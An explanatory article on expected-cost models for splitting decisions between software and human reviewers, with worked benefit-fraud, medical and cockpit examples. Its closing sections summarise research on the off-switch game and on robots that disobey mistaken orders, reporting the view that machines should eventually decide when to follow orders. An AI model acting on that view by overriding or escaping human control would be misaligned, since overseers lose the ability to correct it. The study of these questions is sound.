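# Expected-cost models for dividing decisions between machines and people

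## Errors, costs and the ways to divide a decision

Benefit agencies, banks and hospitals decide thousands of times a month whether to pay a claim, approve a purchase or call a patient back for more tests. Software can settle many of these cases as automated decisions, which take effect without a person looking at the case. An expected-cost model is a way to decide which cases the software should settle and which should go to a person. The modeller estimates how often the software and the person each make mistakes, puts a price on each kind of mistake, adds the cost of the person's time, and picks the arrangement with the lowest total.

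### Function allocation

Engineers studied how to divide a system's jobs between people and machines, which they called function allocation, decades before machine learning researchers did. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, who were thinking about future air traffic control, listed what each did better. They considered people better at improvising and exercising judgment, and machines faster and better at repetitive work.

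Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes three strategies that designers have followed. They can assign each function to people or machines, whichever perform it better; automate whatever technology allows and leave people the rest; or compare costs and keep a human operator wherever automation would be more expensive. All three fix the division in advance, and Inagaki doubts that this suits real work. Pilots, for example, usually steer manually at takeoff, often give navigation to the autopilot in cruise, and may take part of it back for the landing. He also cites the engineer Thomas Sheridan's complaint that a list of strengths is usable only with data about the particular setting, and that those data mostly do not exist.

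Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, showed how to calculate whether a person or an automatic system should watch for equipment failures. The calculation requires the probabilities that each will miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, the probability of a failure before either has checked, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. Dividing benefit claims or X-rays between people and machines requires much the same information.

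### Two kinds of error

Suppose a decision is whether to act on a case or leave it alone. A false positive is acting on a case that needed no action, such as stopping a valid claim. A false negative is leaving alone a case that needed action, such as paying a fraudulent claim.

A test's sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of truly negative cases it clears. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, illustrate both with data on 2,162 men who had prostate biopsies. The test was PSA density, the level of a blood protein divided by the volume of the prostate, and the biopsy result was treated as the truth. At a cutoff of 0.08, the test flagged 489 of the 499 men with clinically significant cancer, a sensitivity of 98 percent, and cleared 263 of the 1,663 men without it, a specificity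 of 16 percent. Raising the cutoff to 0.15 increased specificity to 57 percent but reduced sensitivity to 72 percent. Because moving a cutoff reduces one kind of error and increases the other, choosing it sensibly requires a view on how bad each kind is.

The share of alarms that are correct, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, depends on prevalence, the share of all cases that are truly positive. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide for makers of diagnostic tests, applies a test with 90 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity to two groups of 1,000 people. Where half the people have the condition, 82 percent of alarms are correct. Where 5 percent have it, only 19 percent are, because the 50 ill people produce 45 correct alarms while the 950 healthy people produce 190 false ones. For rare conditions such as fraud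 or cancer, the positive predictive value can therefore be low even when both error rates look acceptable.

Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, but note that study design and the population can change them in practice. An office that buys a fraud detector and relies on the error rates in the vendor's brochure assumes that its own claimants resemble those in the vendor's data.

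### Calibrated probabilities

Error rates describe a whole caseload. To choose an action for one claim, an office needs a probability for that claim, and most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that about 80 percent of the cases a calibrated classifier scores at 0.8 turn out to be positive, and reports that modern classifiers are often poorly calibrated. The usual remedy is post-hoc calibration, which leaves the classifier unchanged and learns a correction to its scores from a separate set of cases with known outcomes.

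A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. If 2 percent of claims are fraudulent, a machine that scored every claim at 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the office choose which claims to examine. It is also common for a classifier to rank cases well but be poorly calibrated. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each piece of evidence as independent of the rest. Their scores tend to put cases in the right order but are usually too close to 0 or 1. An office can safely use such scores to sort a queue, but it will get the expected costs wrong if it multiplies them by sums of money.

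The probability that a language model assigns to the next word is an estimate of how the text will continue. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a model could be perfectly calibrated on words and still give a high probability to a false statement, because the statement is a plausible continuation of the text. Later training towards preferred answers also tends to make models overconfident. An office that used these word probabilities to estimate fraud risk would first have to check them against real outcomes.

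### Expected cost

An error cost is the loss that the modeller assigns to one false positive or one false negative. To get the expected cost of an action, take each way the truth might turn out, multiply its probability by the loss that the action would then bring, and add up the results:

expected cost of an action = sum over possible truths of (probability of that truth × loss from the action if it holds)

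The rule Elkan sets out is to take the action for which this sum is smallest. The losses need not be money, and he also mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

The rule can recommend an action that would be wrong in the more likely case. In Elkan's example of credit card purchases, refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth 20 dollars to the bank, and refusing an honest one costs it 20 dollars because it annoys the customer. Approving an honest purchase earns 2 percent of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. For a purchase of 1,000 dollars with a 10 percent probability of fraud, approval has an expected loss of 82 dollars (a 10 percent chance of losing 1,000, less a 90 percent chance of earning 20), and refusal has an expected loss of 16 dollars. The bank should therefore refuse the purchase, although it is nine times as likely to be honest as fraudulent.

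For a whole caseload the same sum takes this form:

total expected cost = N × [π × m × L₁ + (1 − π) × f × L₂] + R × c

Here N is the number of cases and π the prevalence. The miss rate m is the share of positive cases that go undetected, and f is the share of negative cases acted on by mistake. L₁ and L₂ are the losses from one false negative and one false positive. R is the number of human reviews, and c is the review cost, which is the money, time or attention one review takes whatever its outcome. If waiting causes harm, the sum also includes a delay cost.

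All losses should be measured from the same baseline, and Elkan shows how easy this is to get wrong. A well-known set of German loan data came with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But turning anyone away leaves the bank's cash unchanged. The cost of 1 is a profit the bank failed to make, and the published costs leave out the matching profit on a good loan. Elkan checks the figures with two groups of four customers. In the first, the bank lends to one customer who repays and one who defaults, turns away one of each kind, and ends up 4 poorer. In the second, it lends to four customers who all repay, and ends up 4 richer. The difference is 8, but the published costs make it 6.

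The slip does less harm here than Elkan's two groups suggest, because those groups contain different people. If two policies face the same customers, the difference between them is the same in the published costs as in the bank's cash, so the published costs rank the policies correctly. Scoring every correct decision at zero is therefore safe when comparing ways of handling one caseload, but misleading when the caseloads differ.

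### Four arrangements

If the machine decides alone, every decision is automated and the review cost is zero. If a person decides alone, they review every case without consulting a machine, so each case adds one review cost.

In the next arrangement, the machine produces an answer for each case, and a person reviews it and accepts or overrides it. This is a joint decision because the machine's output and the person's judgment on the same case both affect the outcome. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online forum moderator who reads a message together with the machine's verdict on it, then agrees or disagrees.

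Checking covers a range of practices. Inagaki reproduces a ten-step scale of automation on which, at one step, the computer acts only if the person approves and, at the next, it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. Both steps include a human check, but at the second a reviewer who does nothing lets the output through. Reviewers also differ in how much effort they put into checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a 2026 paper, treats this effort as a burden whose size the worker chooses. In its model, a small change in the ability of the worker or the machine can make the worker switch abruptly from checking the output to accepting it unseen, which means the office's decisions are automated again even if its procedures describe them differently.

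The last arrangement is deferral, in which the machine decides some cases and passes the rest to a reviewer to decide, following a deferral rule. In 1970 Chow studied how far a classifier can reduce its errors by declining to answer some cases. Later work in that line usually assigned a fixed penalty to each declined case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the penalty with the loss from the person's decision on the case, and called the result learning to defer. They give the example of a machine that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Its answer on those cases is still the better one to use if the doctor is even worse at recognising them.

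Deferral and checking both involve a machine and a person, but under deferral only one of them decides any given case. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a machine that reads vital signs and a clinician who takes the patient's history. A deferral rule picks the better of the two predictions for each patient, but neither prediction draws on both sources. A joint decision can draw on both, so its best possible performance is higher. Whether people achieve that performance has to be tested, because a reviewer who sees the machine's answer may use it badly.

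Reviewing deferred cases also differs from deciding every case alone. The deferred cases are a selection, often of the hard ones, and knowing that the machine deferred can influence the reviewer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that clinicians made significantly more false negatives when they learned that the AI had abstained. The clinicians answered written case descriptions, so the size of the effect in a clinic is uncertain, but the result is a reason not to assume that a reviewer's usual error rates apply to deferred cases.

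An institution can use different arrangements for different cases. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) tests a policy that assigns each chest X-ray to the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who sees the AI's output. For one lung abnormality, with no charge for the radiologist's time, the policy assigned 4 of 65 test images to the AI, 39 to the radiologist and 22 to the two together. With a small charge for involving the radiologist, it assigned 60 to the AI. The sample is too small to settle how radiology should work, but it shows how much the assignment can depend on the cost of review.

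### A benefit office

In this example, a benefit office must decide which claims to pay. A positive case is a fraudulent claim, and acting means stopping payment. The office and all the figures are invented.

| Input (invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Claims per month | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claims among them | 200 |
| Machine: share of frauds missed | 20% |
| Machine: share of valid claims wrongly stopped | 3% |
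| Reviewer alone: share of frauds missed | 30% |
| Reviewer alone: share of valid claims wrongly stopped | 1% |
| Cost of one review | 20 euros |
| Loss from paying a fraudulent claim | 2,000 euros to the office |
| Loss from stopping a valid claim | 100 euros to the office and 1,500 euros to the claimant |

Two percent of the claims are fraudulent (the prevalence). The machine catches 80 percent of fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 97 percent of honest ones (its specificity), while the reviewer catches 70 percent and passes 99 percent. Correct decisions are given a cost of zero, which is safe here because every arrangement handles the same 10,000 claims. When an honest claim is wrongly stopped, most of the loss falls on the claimant, who is the decision subject (the person the office is deciding about), and that loss never appears in the office's accounts.

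The table gives no error rates for a reviewer who sees the machine's output or for one who handles only deferred claims, and its other figures aren't enough to calculate them. The reviewer misses 30 percent of frauds overall, and those could include all of the frauds the machine misses or none of them. If they include all of them, a second look at the claims the machine passed would catch no fraud.

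## Comparing machine, human and joint decisions

The benefit office can use the method that Sheridan and Parasuraman devised for equipment failures to work out whether to give all its claims to the machine or to a reviewer. The same arithmetic extends to joint decisions.

### The criterion for a whole task

The error rates are the only inputs to Sheridan and Parasuraman's model that depend on whether a machine or a person does the job, so a missed failure counts equally whichever of them missed it.

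Let B₁ be the benefit of catching a positive case and C₁ the cost of missing one. Let B₀ be the benefit of leaving a negative case alone and C₀ the cost of acting on it. With a miss rate of m and a false-positive rate of f, the expected value per case is:

π × [(1 − m) × B₁ − m × C₁] + (1 − π) × [(1 − f) × B₀ − f × C₀]

The criterion gives the task to whichever party has the higher value. The difference between the two values depends on the benefits and costs only through the sums B₁ + C₁ and B₀ + C₀. These sums are the losses L₁ and L₂ from the previous section, each measured against the correct decision.

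The office also pays for each review, so the review cost c joins the comparison. Writing r for the reviewer and a for the automated system, the machine is cheaper when:

π × L₁ × (mᵣ − mₐ) + (1 − π) × L₂ × (fᵣ − fₐ) + c > 0

At the office's own costs, the first term is 0.02 × 2,000 × 0.10, or 4 euros per claim, which favours the machine because it misses fewer frauds. The second is 0.98 × 100 × (−0.02), or −1.96 euros, which favours the reviewer, who stops fewer valid claims. A review also costs 20 euros, so the machine's expected cost is 22.04 euros lower per claim.

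Extreme values show which inputs matter. If a missed case is ruinous, the first term outweighs the others and the task goes to whichever party misses fewer cases. If positive cases are very rare, the first term is close to zero, and a reviewer is worth paying only if the false positives they avoid would cost more than their time. At the office, avoiding false positives saves at most 2 euros per claim and a review costs 20 euros, so the reviewer is never the cheaper choice, whatever the prevalence. If reviews were free, the reviewer would be cheaper below a prevalence of about 1 percent and the machine would be cheaper above it.

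### What each arrangement costs the office

If the machine decides alone, the office pays 40 fraudulent claims, which costs 80,000 euros, and stops 294 valid claims, which costs 29,400. The total is 109,400 euros a month. If the reviewer decides alone, the office pays 60 fraudulent claims (120,000 euros), stops 98 valid claims (9,800) and pays for 10,000 reviews (200,000), for a total of 329,800 euros a month.

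Most of the gap between the two totals is the cost of the reviewer's time. Even a reviewer who never made a mistake would cost 200,000 euros, nearly twice the machine's total including its errors. However accurate the reviewer is, reading every claim can be justified only if each review costs less than 10.94 euros. These figures count only the office's own costs. Including the claimants' losses would make the machine's total the higher one.

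An office uneasy about software stopping payments might have a reviewer check only the claims that the machine flags. The machine flags 160 fraudulent claims and 294 valid ones, so the 454 reviews cost 9,080 euros. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the machine's, the reviewer releases all but about 3 of the valid claims, which saves 29,100 euros. But the reviewer also releases 30 percent of the fraudulent claims, or 48, which costs 96,000 euros. Including the 40 that the machine missed, the office pays 88 fraudulent claims, and the total cost rises to about 185,400 euros.

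The check does harm because the reviewer sees only the claims that the machine flagged, and so can release those claims but cannot catch fraud that the machine missed. Releasing a legitimate claim saves the office the 100 euros that a false alarm costs, but releasing a fraudulent one costs it 2,000 euros.

### Both must agree, or either can flag

When the reviewer checks only the flagged claims, the office stops a payment only if the machine and the reviewer both decide against it. Under the opposite rule, the office stops a payment if either decides against it. To apply that rule, the reviewer reads the 9,546 claims that the machine passed and leaves the flagged ones stopped.

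If the machine and the person make independent errors, requiring both to flag a case lowers the false-positive rate to 0.03 percent (3 percent of 1 percent) but raises the miss rate to 44 percent, because a fraud escapes if either one misses it. Letting either one flag a case lowers the miss rate to 6 percent (20 percent of 30 percent) but raises the false-positive rate to almost 4 percent.

| Arrangement | Frauds paid | Valid claims stopped | Reviews | Cost of errors (euros) | Total cost (euros) |
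|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 40 | 294 | 0 | 109,400 | 109,400 |
| Reviewer alone | 60 | 98 | 10,000 | 129,800 | 329,800 |
| Both must agree | 88 | 3 | 454 | 176,300 | 185,400 |
| Either can flag | 12 | 389 | 9,546 | 62,900 | 253,800 |

Letting either party flag a claim gives by far the lowest cost of errors, but the reviews cost more than four times what they save. This arrangement would become the cheapest if a review cost less than about 4.90 euros. With these rules, the office can therefore reduce its cheaper error with few reviews, but it needs a reviewer for nearly every claim to reduce the expensive one.

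A better reviewer would not treat flagged and unflagged claims alike. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes a person who knows how accurate the machine is and updates the probability of a positive case once the machine has classified it. The person then sets the standard of evidence that maximises expected value at the new probability. In signal detection theory, which studies how to pick out real signals from noise, that standard is a ratio. The person should act when the evidence is more likely to come from a positive case than from a negative one by at least this factor:

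(1 − p) / p × L₂ / L₁

Here p is the probability that the case is positive. For a claim the machine has not assessed, p is 2 percent and the factor is 2.45. For a claim the machine passed, the factor rises to about 12. For a flagged claim, p is 35 percent and the factor falls to 0.09, so the reviewer should release the claim only on evidence at least 11 times as likely to come from a valid claim as from a fraudulent one.

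The reviewer in the example doesn't meet that last standard. They clear 99 percent of valid claims and 30 percent of frauds, so a clearance is only 3.3 times as likely for a valid claim as for a fraud. About 14 percent of the flagged claims they clear are still fraudulent. Paying a cleared claim has an expected loss of 283 euros, while keeping it stopped has an expected loss to the office of 86 euros. On these figures, the office should ignore the clearance and so need not have paid for the review. The reviewer's objections are much stronger evidence, because they are 70 times as likely for a fraud as for a valid claim. That is well above the ratio of 12 needed to stop a claim that the machine passed.

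### Alarms with a human monitor

Engineers met the same problem in cockpits and control rooms, where an automatic alarm alerts a person, who then checks the readings. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the alarm and the person as two detectors receiving partly correlated, noisy information. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold does not give the best joint performance, and that adjusting it to the person's workload could greatly improve that performance.

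The office can see the effect in its own figures if it assumes that the machine's scores for valid and fraudulent claims follow two bell curves of equal width. When the machine decides alone, the cheapest threshold flags about 85 percent of frauds and 5 percent of valid claims. When a reviewer checks every flag, the cheapest threshold is lower because the reviewer will release most of the valid claims. It flags about 93 percent of frauds and 11 percent of valid claims. Using this lower threshold cuts the cost of the second check from 185,400 to about 165,000 euros.

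That is still more than the machine alone costs, and no other threshold would bring it down to the machine's cost. If the reviewer must agree before a payment is stopped, the office pays at least the 60 frauds that the reviewer misses, which cost 120,000 euros, excluding the cost of reviews.

Signal detection theory also puts a ceiling on what a pair can achieve. It measures a detector by d′ (read "d prime"), the distance between the average readings for positive and negative cases in standard deviations. Moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged. As the *ResQu* paper recounts, Pollack and Madans showed that the best possible pair reaches:

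d′ of the pair = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the machine²)

A joint decision reaches the ceiling on d′, which measures how well frauds are separated from valid claims, only if both parties pass on their full degree of suspicion and an optimal rule combines the two. At the office, d′ is about 2.7 for the machine and 2.9 for the reviewer, so the ceiling is 3.9. Letting either party flag achieves 3.3 and requiring agreement achieves 3.6, because a yes or no leaves out how suspicious each party was. Requiring agreement has the highest d′ of the four arrangements, yet it costs the office far more than the machine alone, because its threshold for flagging is too high for an office that loses 20 times as much from a missed fraud as from a stopped valid claim.

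Real pairs often fall short of these calculations. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, review evidence that people aided by a machine more reliable than themselves do better than they would alone, but worse than if they had followed the machine. People may also keep relying on a poor machine when they would do better to ignore it. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* compares the performance of people using an aid with models of how they combine its judgments with their own, ranging from perfectly efficient to highly inefficient.

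### Fixed error rates, independence and known costs

The totals are based on a reviewer who misses 30 percent of frauds whether they read 454 claims or 10,000. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) instead models the person's hit and false-alarm rates as depending on how many cases the machine refers. The expected cost of referring one claim then depends on how many others are referred with it, so the office has to choose the whole batch together.

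Error rates can also change with the machine's threshold. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target while watching for aircraft on a collision course, helped by an alert that was wrong a quarter of the time. In one experiment the alert produced as many misses as false alarms, and in the other, four false alarms for every miss. The pilots complied less with the alert that gave more false alarms, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Yet their accuracy and cursor tracking were better with that alert, and Wickens and Colcombe concluded that there is a case for tolerating more false alarms.

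About half the events in those experiments were real conflicts, so the result is a weak guide to an office where 2 percent of claims are fraudulent. Wickens and Colcombe cite Sorkin and Woods as showing that a person with an alarm may outperform the person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare. At the lower threshold calculated above, 85 percent of the office's flags would be false. If reviewers responded by clearing flags more casually, the saving of 20,000 euros could disappear.

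The office has least reason to assume that errors are independent, since the machine and the reviewer read the same claim forms. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who receive a machine's advice and fail to notice that it overlaps with what they already know. If the overlap is moderate, the machine should decide alone only when it is better than the person by some margin, but if the overlap is severe, any advantage is enough. In this model, a person who allowed for the overlap correctly would always add something, though perhaps not enough to justify the cost of a review. Correlated errors would change the table's figures for both joint designs, but they would not make the second check worthwhile, because at least 60 frauds would be missed however the errors overlapped.

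The criterion also needs agreed costs. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value, which matter most when nobody can state the losses with confidence. Even when the losses are known, they may depend on who made the mistake. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) multiplies the cost of a machine's errors by a factor λ, because a planner may count them as worse than a person's, for instance if they are harder to find and correct. For the office, the reviewer would have the lower expected cost for the whole caseload only if λ exceeded 3.

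*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* shows that automating some claims can be worthwhile even when λ is large. If the machine almost never errs on certain claims, multiplying its errors on them by three or ten makes little difference. These claims can't be identified from totals for the whole task, so a planner who looks only at totals may wrongly conclude that a large λ rules out all automation.

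Which party should decide can change within seconds. Inagaki analysed what should happen when an alarm reports engine failure during a take-off run. The alarm may be false, and the pilot has a second or two to decide whether to stop. Pilots are supposed to abort below a certain speed and continue above it. Inagaki compared the expected losses once the alarm had sounded and showed that the pilot should decide when the aircraft is well below that speed, but the computer should decide when the aircraft has almost reached it and the pilot might hesitate. Assigning every such decision to the same party would therefore give worse results, which the parties' average error rates would not reveal.

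## When to send a single case to a person

The office's machine gives each claim a score, but the comparisons so far used only whether that score was above or below a threshold. Of the 454 flagged claims, 35 percent are fraudulent, but some are far more suspicious than others. If the scores are calibrated, the office can treat each score as the probability p that the claim is fraudulent and choose the action with the lowest expected cost for that claim.

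### Chow's reject rule

The basic rule comes from work on machines that read characters. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a problem of statistical inference, in which the designer assigns weights to errors, rejections and correct readings and looks for the lowest expected risk. When the machine rejects a case, it declines to classify it, and someone then typically has to deal with it by a more elaborate procedure, such as classifying it by hand (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*).

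Suppose that every error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and a rejection costs c. If the most probable class has probability q, an answer is wrong with probability 1 − q, so that is its expected cost. Rejecting is cheaper when 1 − q is greater than c. With two classes, and p as the probability of the positive one, the machine should reject when:

c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c

If c is 0.2, the machine answers "positive" when the probability of positive is above 0.8, answers "negative" when it is below 0.2, and rejects the cases in between. If c is more than 0.5, the machine should never reject, because choosing the more probable of two classes is wrong at most half the time.

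Correct answers may also have a cost. The threshold then depends, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes, on this ratio:

(cost of rejecting − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer)

In 1970 Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors for the same share of rejections, provided the machine's probabilities are exactly right.

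This version of the rule assigns the same cost to every error and a fixed cost to every rejection. At the office, the two kinds of error have very different costs, and the reviewer gets some of the deferred claims wrong.

### Pay, stop or defer

For a claim with fraud probability p, the office's three options have these expected costs:

pay: p × L₁

stop: (1 − p) × L₂

defer: c + p × mᵣ × L₁ + (1 − p) × fᵣ × L₂

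As in the previous section, a missed fraud costs the office L₁ (2,000 euros), a wrongly stopped claim costs L₂ (100 euros), and a review costs c (20 euros). Without a reviewer, the office should pay a claim if its probability of fraud is below L₂ / (L₁ + L₂), or 4.8 percent, and stop it if the probability is higher.

If the reviewer makes no errors, deferring costs 20 euros whatever the value of p. Paying has a higher expected cost than deferring when p is above 20/2,000, or 1 percent. Stopping has a higher expected cost than deferring when the probability that the claim is valid is above 20/100, which means p is below 80 percent. The office should therefore pay when p is below 1 percent, stop when it is above 80 percent and defer in between. This middle range is called the deferral band.

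The band is lopsided because the errors on either side of it have different costs. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) work through a similar case, in which a machine predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100 times the cost of a review, and the cost of a false alarm at 3 times. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" needs checking if its chance of being wrong is above 1 percent, but a prediction of "too warm" needs checking only if that chance is above 33 percent. The costs are illustrative, and no fishery agency measured them.

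A manager can also use the formulas to infer costs from review thresholds. Someone who cannot say what a missed fraud costs may still be willing to say that a person should review every claim with a fraud probability between 1 and 80 percent. If the reviewer is perfect, those thresholds imply that a missed fraud costs as much as 100 reviews and a wrongly stopped claim as much as 5. The manager can then consider whether those costs look right.

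With the example's reviewer, who misses 30 percent of frauds and stops 1 percent of valid claims, deferring a claim costs 21 + 599p euros, where p is the probability of fraud. Deferring costs less than paying the claim when p is above 1.5 percent, and less than stopping it when p is below 11.3 percent.

| Fraud probability | Pay (euros) | Stop (euros) | Defer to a perfect reviewer (euros) | Defer to the example's reviewer (euros) | Cheapest with the example's reviewer |
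|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 99.5 | 20 | 24 | Pay |
| 5% | 100 | 95 | 20 | 51 | Defer |
| 10% | 200 | 90 | 20 | 81 | Defer |
| 30% | 600 | 70 | 20 | 201 | Stop |
| 50% | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 321 | Stop |
| 90% | 1,800 | 10 | 20 | 560 | Stop |

The lower limit barely moves, because few claims near it are fraudulent and the reviewer rarely stops a valid one. The upper limit falls from 80 to 11.3 percent because the reviewer releases 30 percent of the frauds they see. At a 30 percent probability of fraud, for example, those releases cost an expected 180 euros per claim, whereas stopping the claim unread costs 70. Even free reviews would raise the upper limit only to about 14 percent, while counting the claimant's losses as well as the office's would raise it to about 72 percent.

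For any costs and error rates, the limits are:

lower limit = (c + fᵣ × L₂) / ((1 − mᵣ) × L₁ + fᵣ × L₂)

upper limit = ((1 − fᵣ) × L₂ − c) / ((1 − fᵣ) × L₂ + mᵣ × L₁)

These limits explain why a second check on flagged claims cost the office money. The average flagged claim, at 35 percent, is well above the band, and the average passed claim, at 0.4 percent, is well below it. The claims worth reviewing are near the machine's threshold, so a rule that sends the reviewer every flagged claim, or every passed claim, also sends many that aren't worth reviewing.

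Deferring only the claims in the band makes the reviewer worth employing. If the machine's scores follow the two bell curves assumed earlier, about 860 of the 10,000 claims fall in the band, and 35 of those are fraudulent. The office's total cost is then about 88,000 euros a month, compared with about 105,000 for the machine alone at its cheapest threshold.

That saving assumes the reviewer's usual error rates hold for deferred claims, but they may not. If the reviewer missed half the frauds among these 860 claims, the band would shrink to between 2.1 and 7.2 percent. It disappears when the reviewer's miss rate and false-positive rate on these claims total more than 79 percent. So a fairly poor reviewer can still be worth consulting, but only on a narrow range of claims.

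### The same choice in medicine and office software

A doctor who suspects a disease can withhold treatment, treat at once or order a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, order the test between the two thresholds, and treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. The thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

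Withholding treatment is like paying a claim, treating is like stopping it, and testing is like deferring it. The test's risk takes the place of the review cost, and its error rates take the place of the reviewer's. An unreliable test therefore narrows the range just as an unreliable reviewer does. A doctor who is already fairly sure that a patient has a serious disease should not withhold treatment because of a negative result from a test that often misses the disease.

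Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied the same reasoning to software that offers help. His example was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz gave each option one utility if the user wanted the service and another if they did not. The expected utility of each option is a straight line when plotted against the probability, and the best option at any probability is the one whose line is highest.

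Asking whether the user wants an appointment is usually less annoying than creating an unwanted one, but more annoying than creating a wanted one without asking. Asking therefore has the highest expected utility when the probability that the user wants the appointment is intermediate. This gives one threshold between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

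Unlike the benefit office, LookOut could ask the person whose wishes it was guessing, so the answer was close to infallible and the main drawback of asking was the interruption. Horvitz pointed out that the harm from interrupting varies. An unwanted appointment does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should require a higher probability before it acts. A fixed pair of thresholds would ignore such changes.

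### What a review is worth

The information from a review is worth the expected loss it prevents. Without a reviewer, the office would pay or stop a claim, whichever had the lower expected cost. A perfect reviewer would eliminate that cost, so no review of the claim can be worth more. At the office's costs, this limit is highest at a probability of 4.8 percent, where paying and stopping each have an expected cost of about 95 euros. The reviewer in the example would prevent about 66 euros of that.

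Information has value only if it could change the decision. In the example, the reviewer could not change the decision on a claim with a 50 percent probability of fraud, because the claim would still be too suspicious to pay even if the reviewer cleared it. The office should ignore the reviewer's clearance of an average flagged claim for the same reason.

Decision theorists have proved that free information never has a negative expected value for someone who can ignore it. The office can't ignore the reviewer's verdict on a deferred claim, because the verdict is final and the office has to pay any claim the reviewer clears. Deferring a 50 percent claim would therefore raise the expected cost of errors from 50 to about 300 euros, even if the review were free.

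### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the value of information to study whether a machine would have reason to let people turn it off. In the model, a robot wants to do what is best for a person and is considering an action. The robot is uncertain what the action is worth to the person, but the person knows. The robot can act immediately, announce the action and wait so that the person can switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

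If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. A perfect judge would allow the good action and block the bad one, which raises the expected value to 9. Asking a person can therefore add at most 5, the expected loss that a perfect judge prevents, and is not worthwhile if its drawbacks outweigh that gain.

Now suppose the judge errs 10 percent of the time on both good and bad actions. They allow the good action 90 percent of the time, which contributes 8.1, and the bad one 10 percent of the time, which subtracts 0.5. Asking is worth 7.6 before its cost, compared with 4 for acting at once, so it is better only if it costs less than 3.6. If the judge erred more than about 36 percent of the time, acting at once would be better even if asking cost nothing.

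Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that if the person never errs, waiting is at least as good as either alternative, and strictly better if the action might turn out good or bad. The robot gains from leaving its off switch working because the person presses it only when the action would be harmful.

The result weakens if people make mistakes, because the robot's uncertainty then matters. If the action above were good with probability 0.99, acting at once would be worth 9.4, while asking the judge who errs 10 percent of the time would be worth only about 8.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

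The value of asking a fallible person depends on which mistakes they make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. In their formula, a person who wrongly blocks the +10 action 10 percent of the time would allow the −50 action about once in 59,000 times, and asking them would be worth 8.1 instead of 7.6. Whether real reviewers are that much more careful with serious cases is an empirical question. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that such assumptions about human error are typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on five statistics.

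### Overruling the person

In the off-switch game, a robot that asks a person must accept the answer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that may disobey. A person gives the robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken, and the robot uses them to estimate what the person wants. It then takes the action that best fits this estimate, even if the person ordered a different one.

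Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better if the person sometimes errs. When the person errs more often, the eventual gain is larger but takes longer to appear, because mistaken orders are weaker evidence of what the person wants.

The proof assumes that the robot considers everything the person cares about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some of those considerations from the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that followed every order. Adding irrelevant considerations was much less harmful, since the robot became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed. As a safeguard, they suggest that the robot obey for a trial period and check how often its own estimate would have led it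 to the action it was ordered to take. If its choices would often have differed from the orders, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

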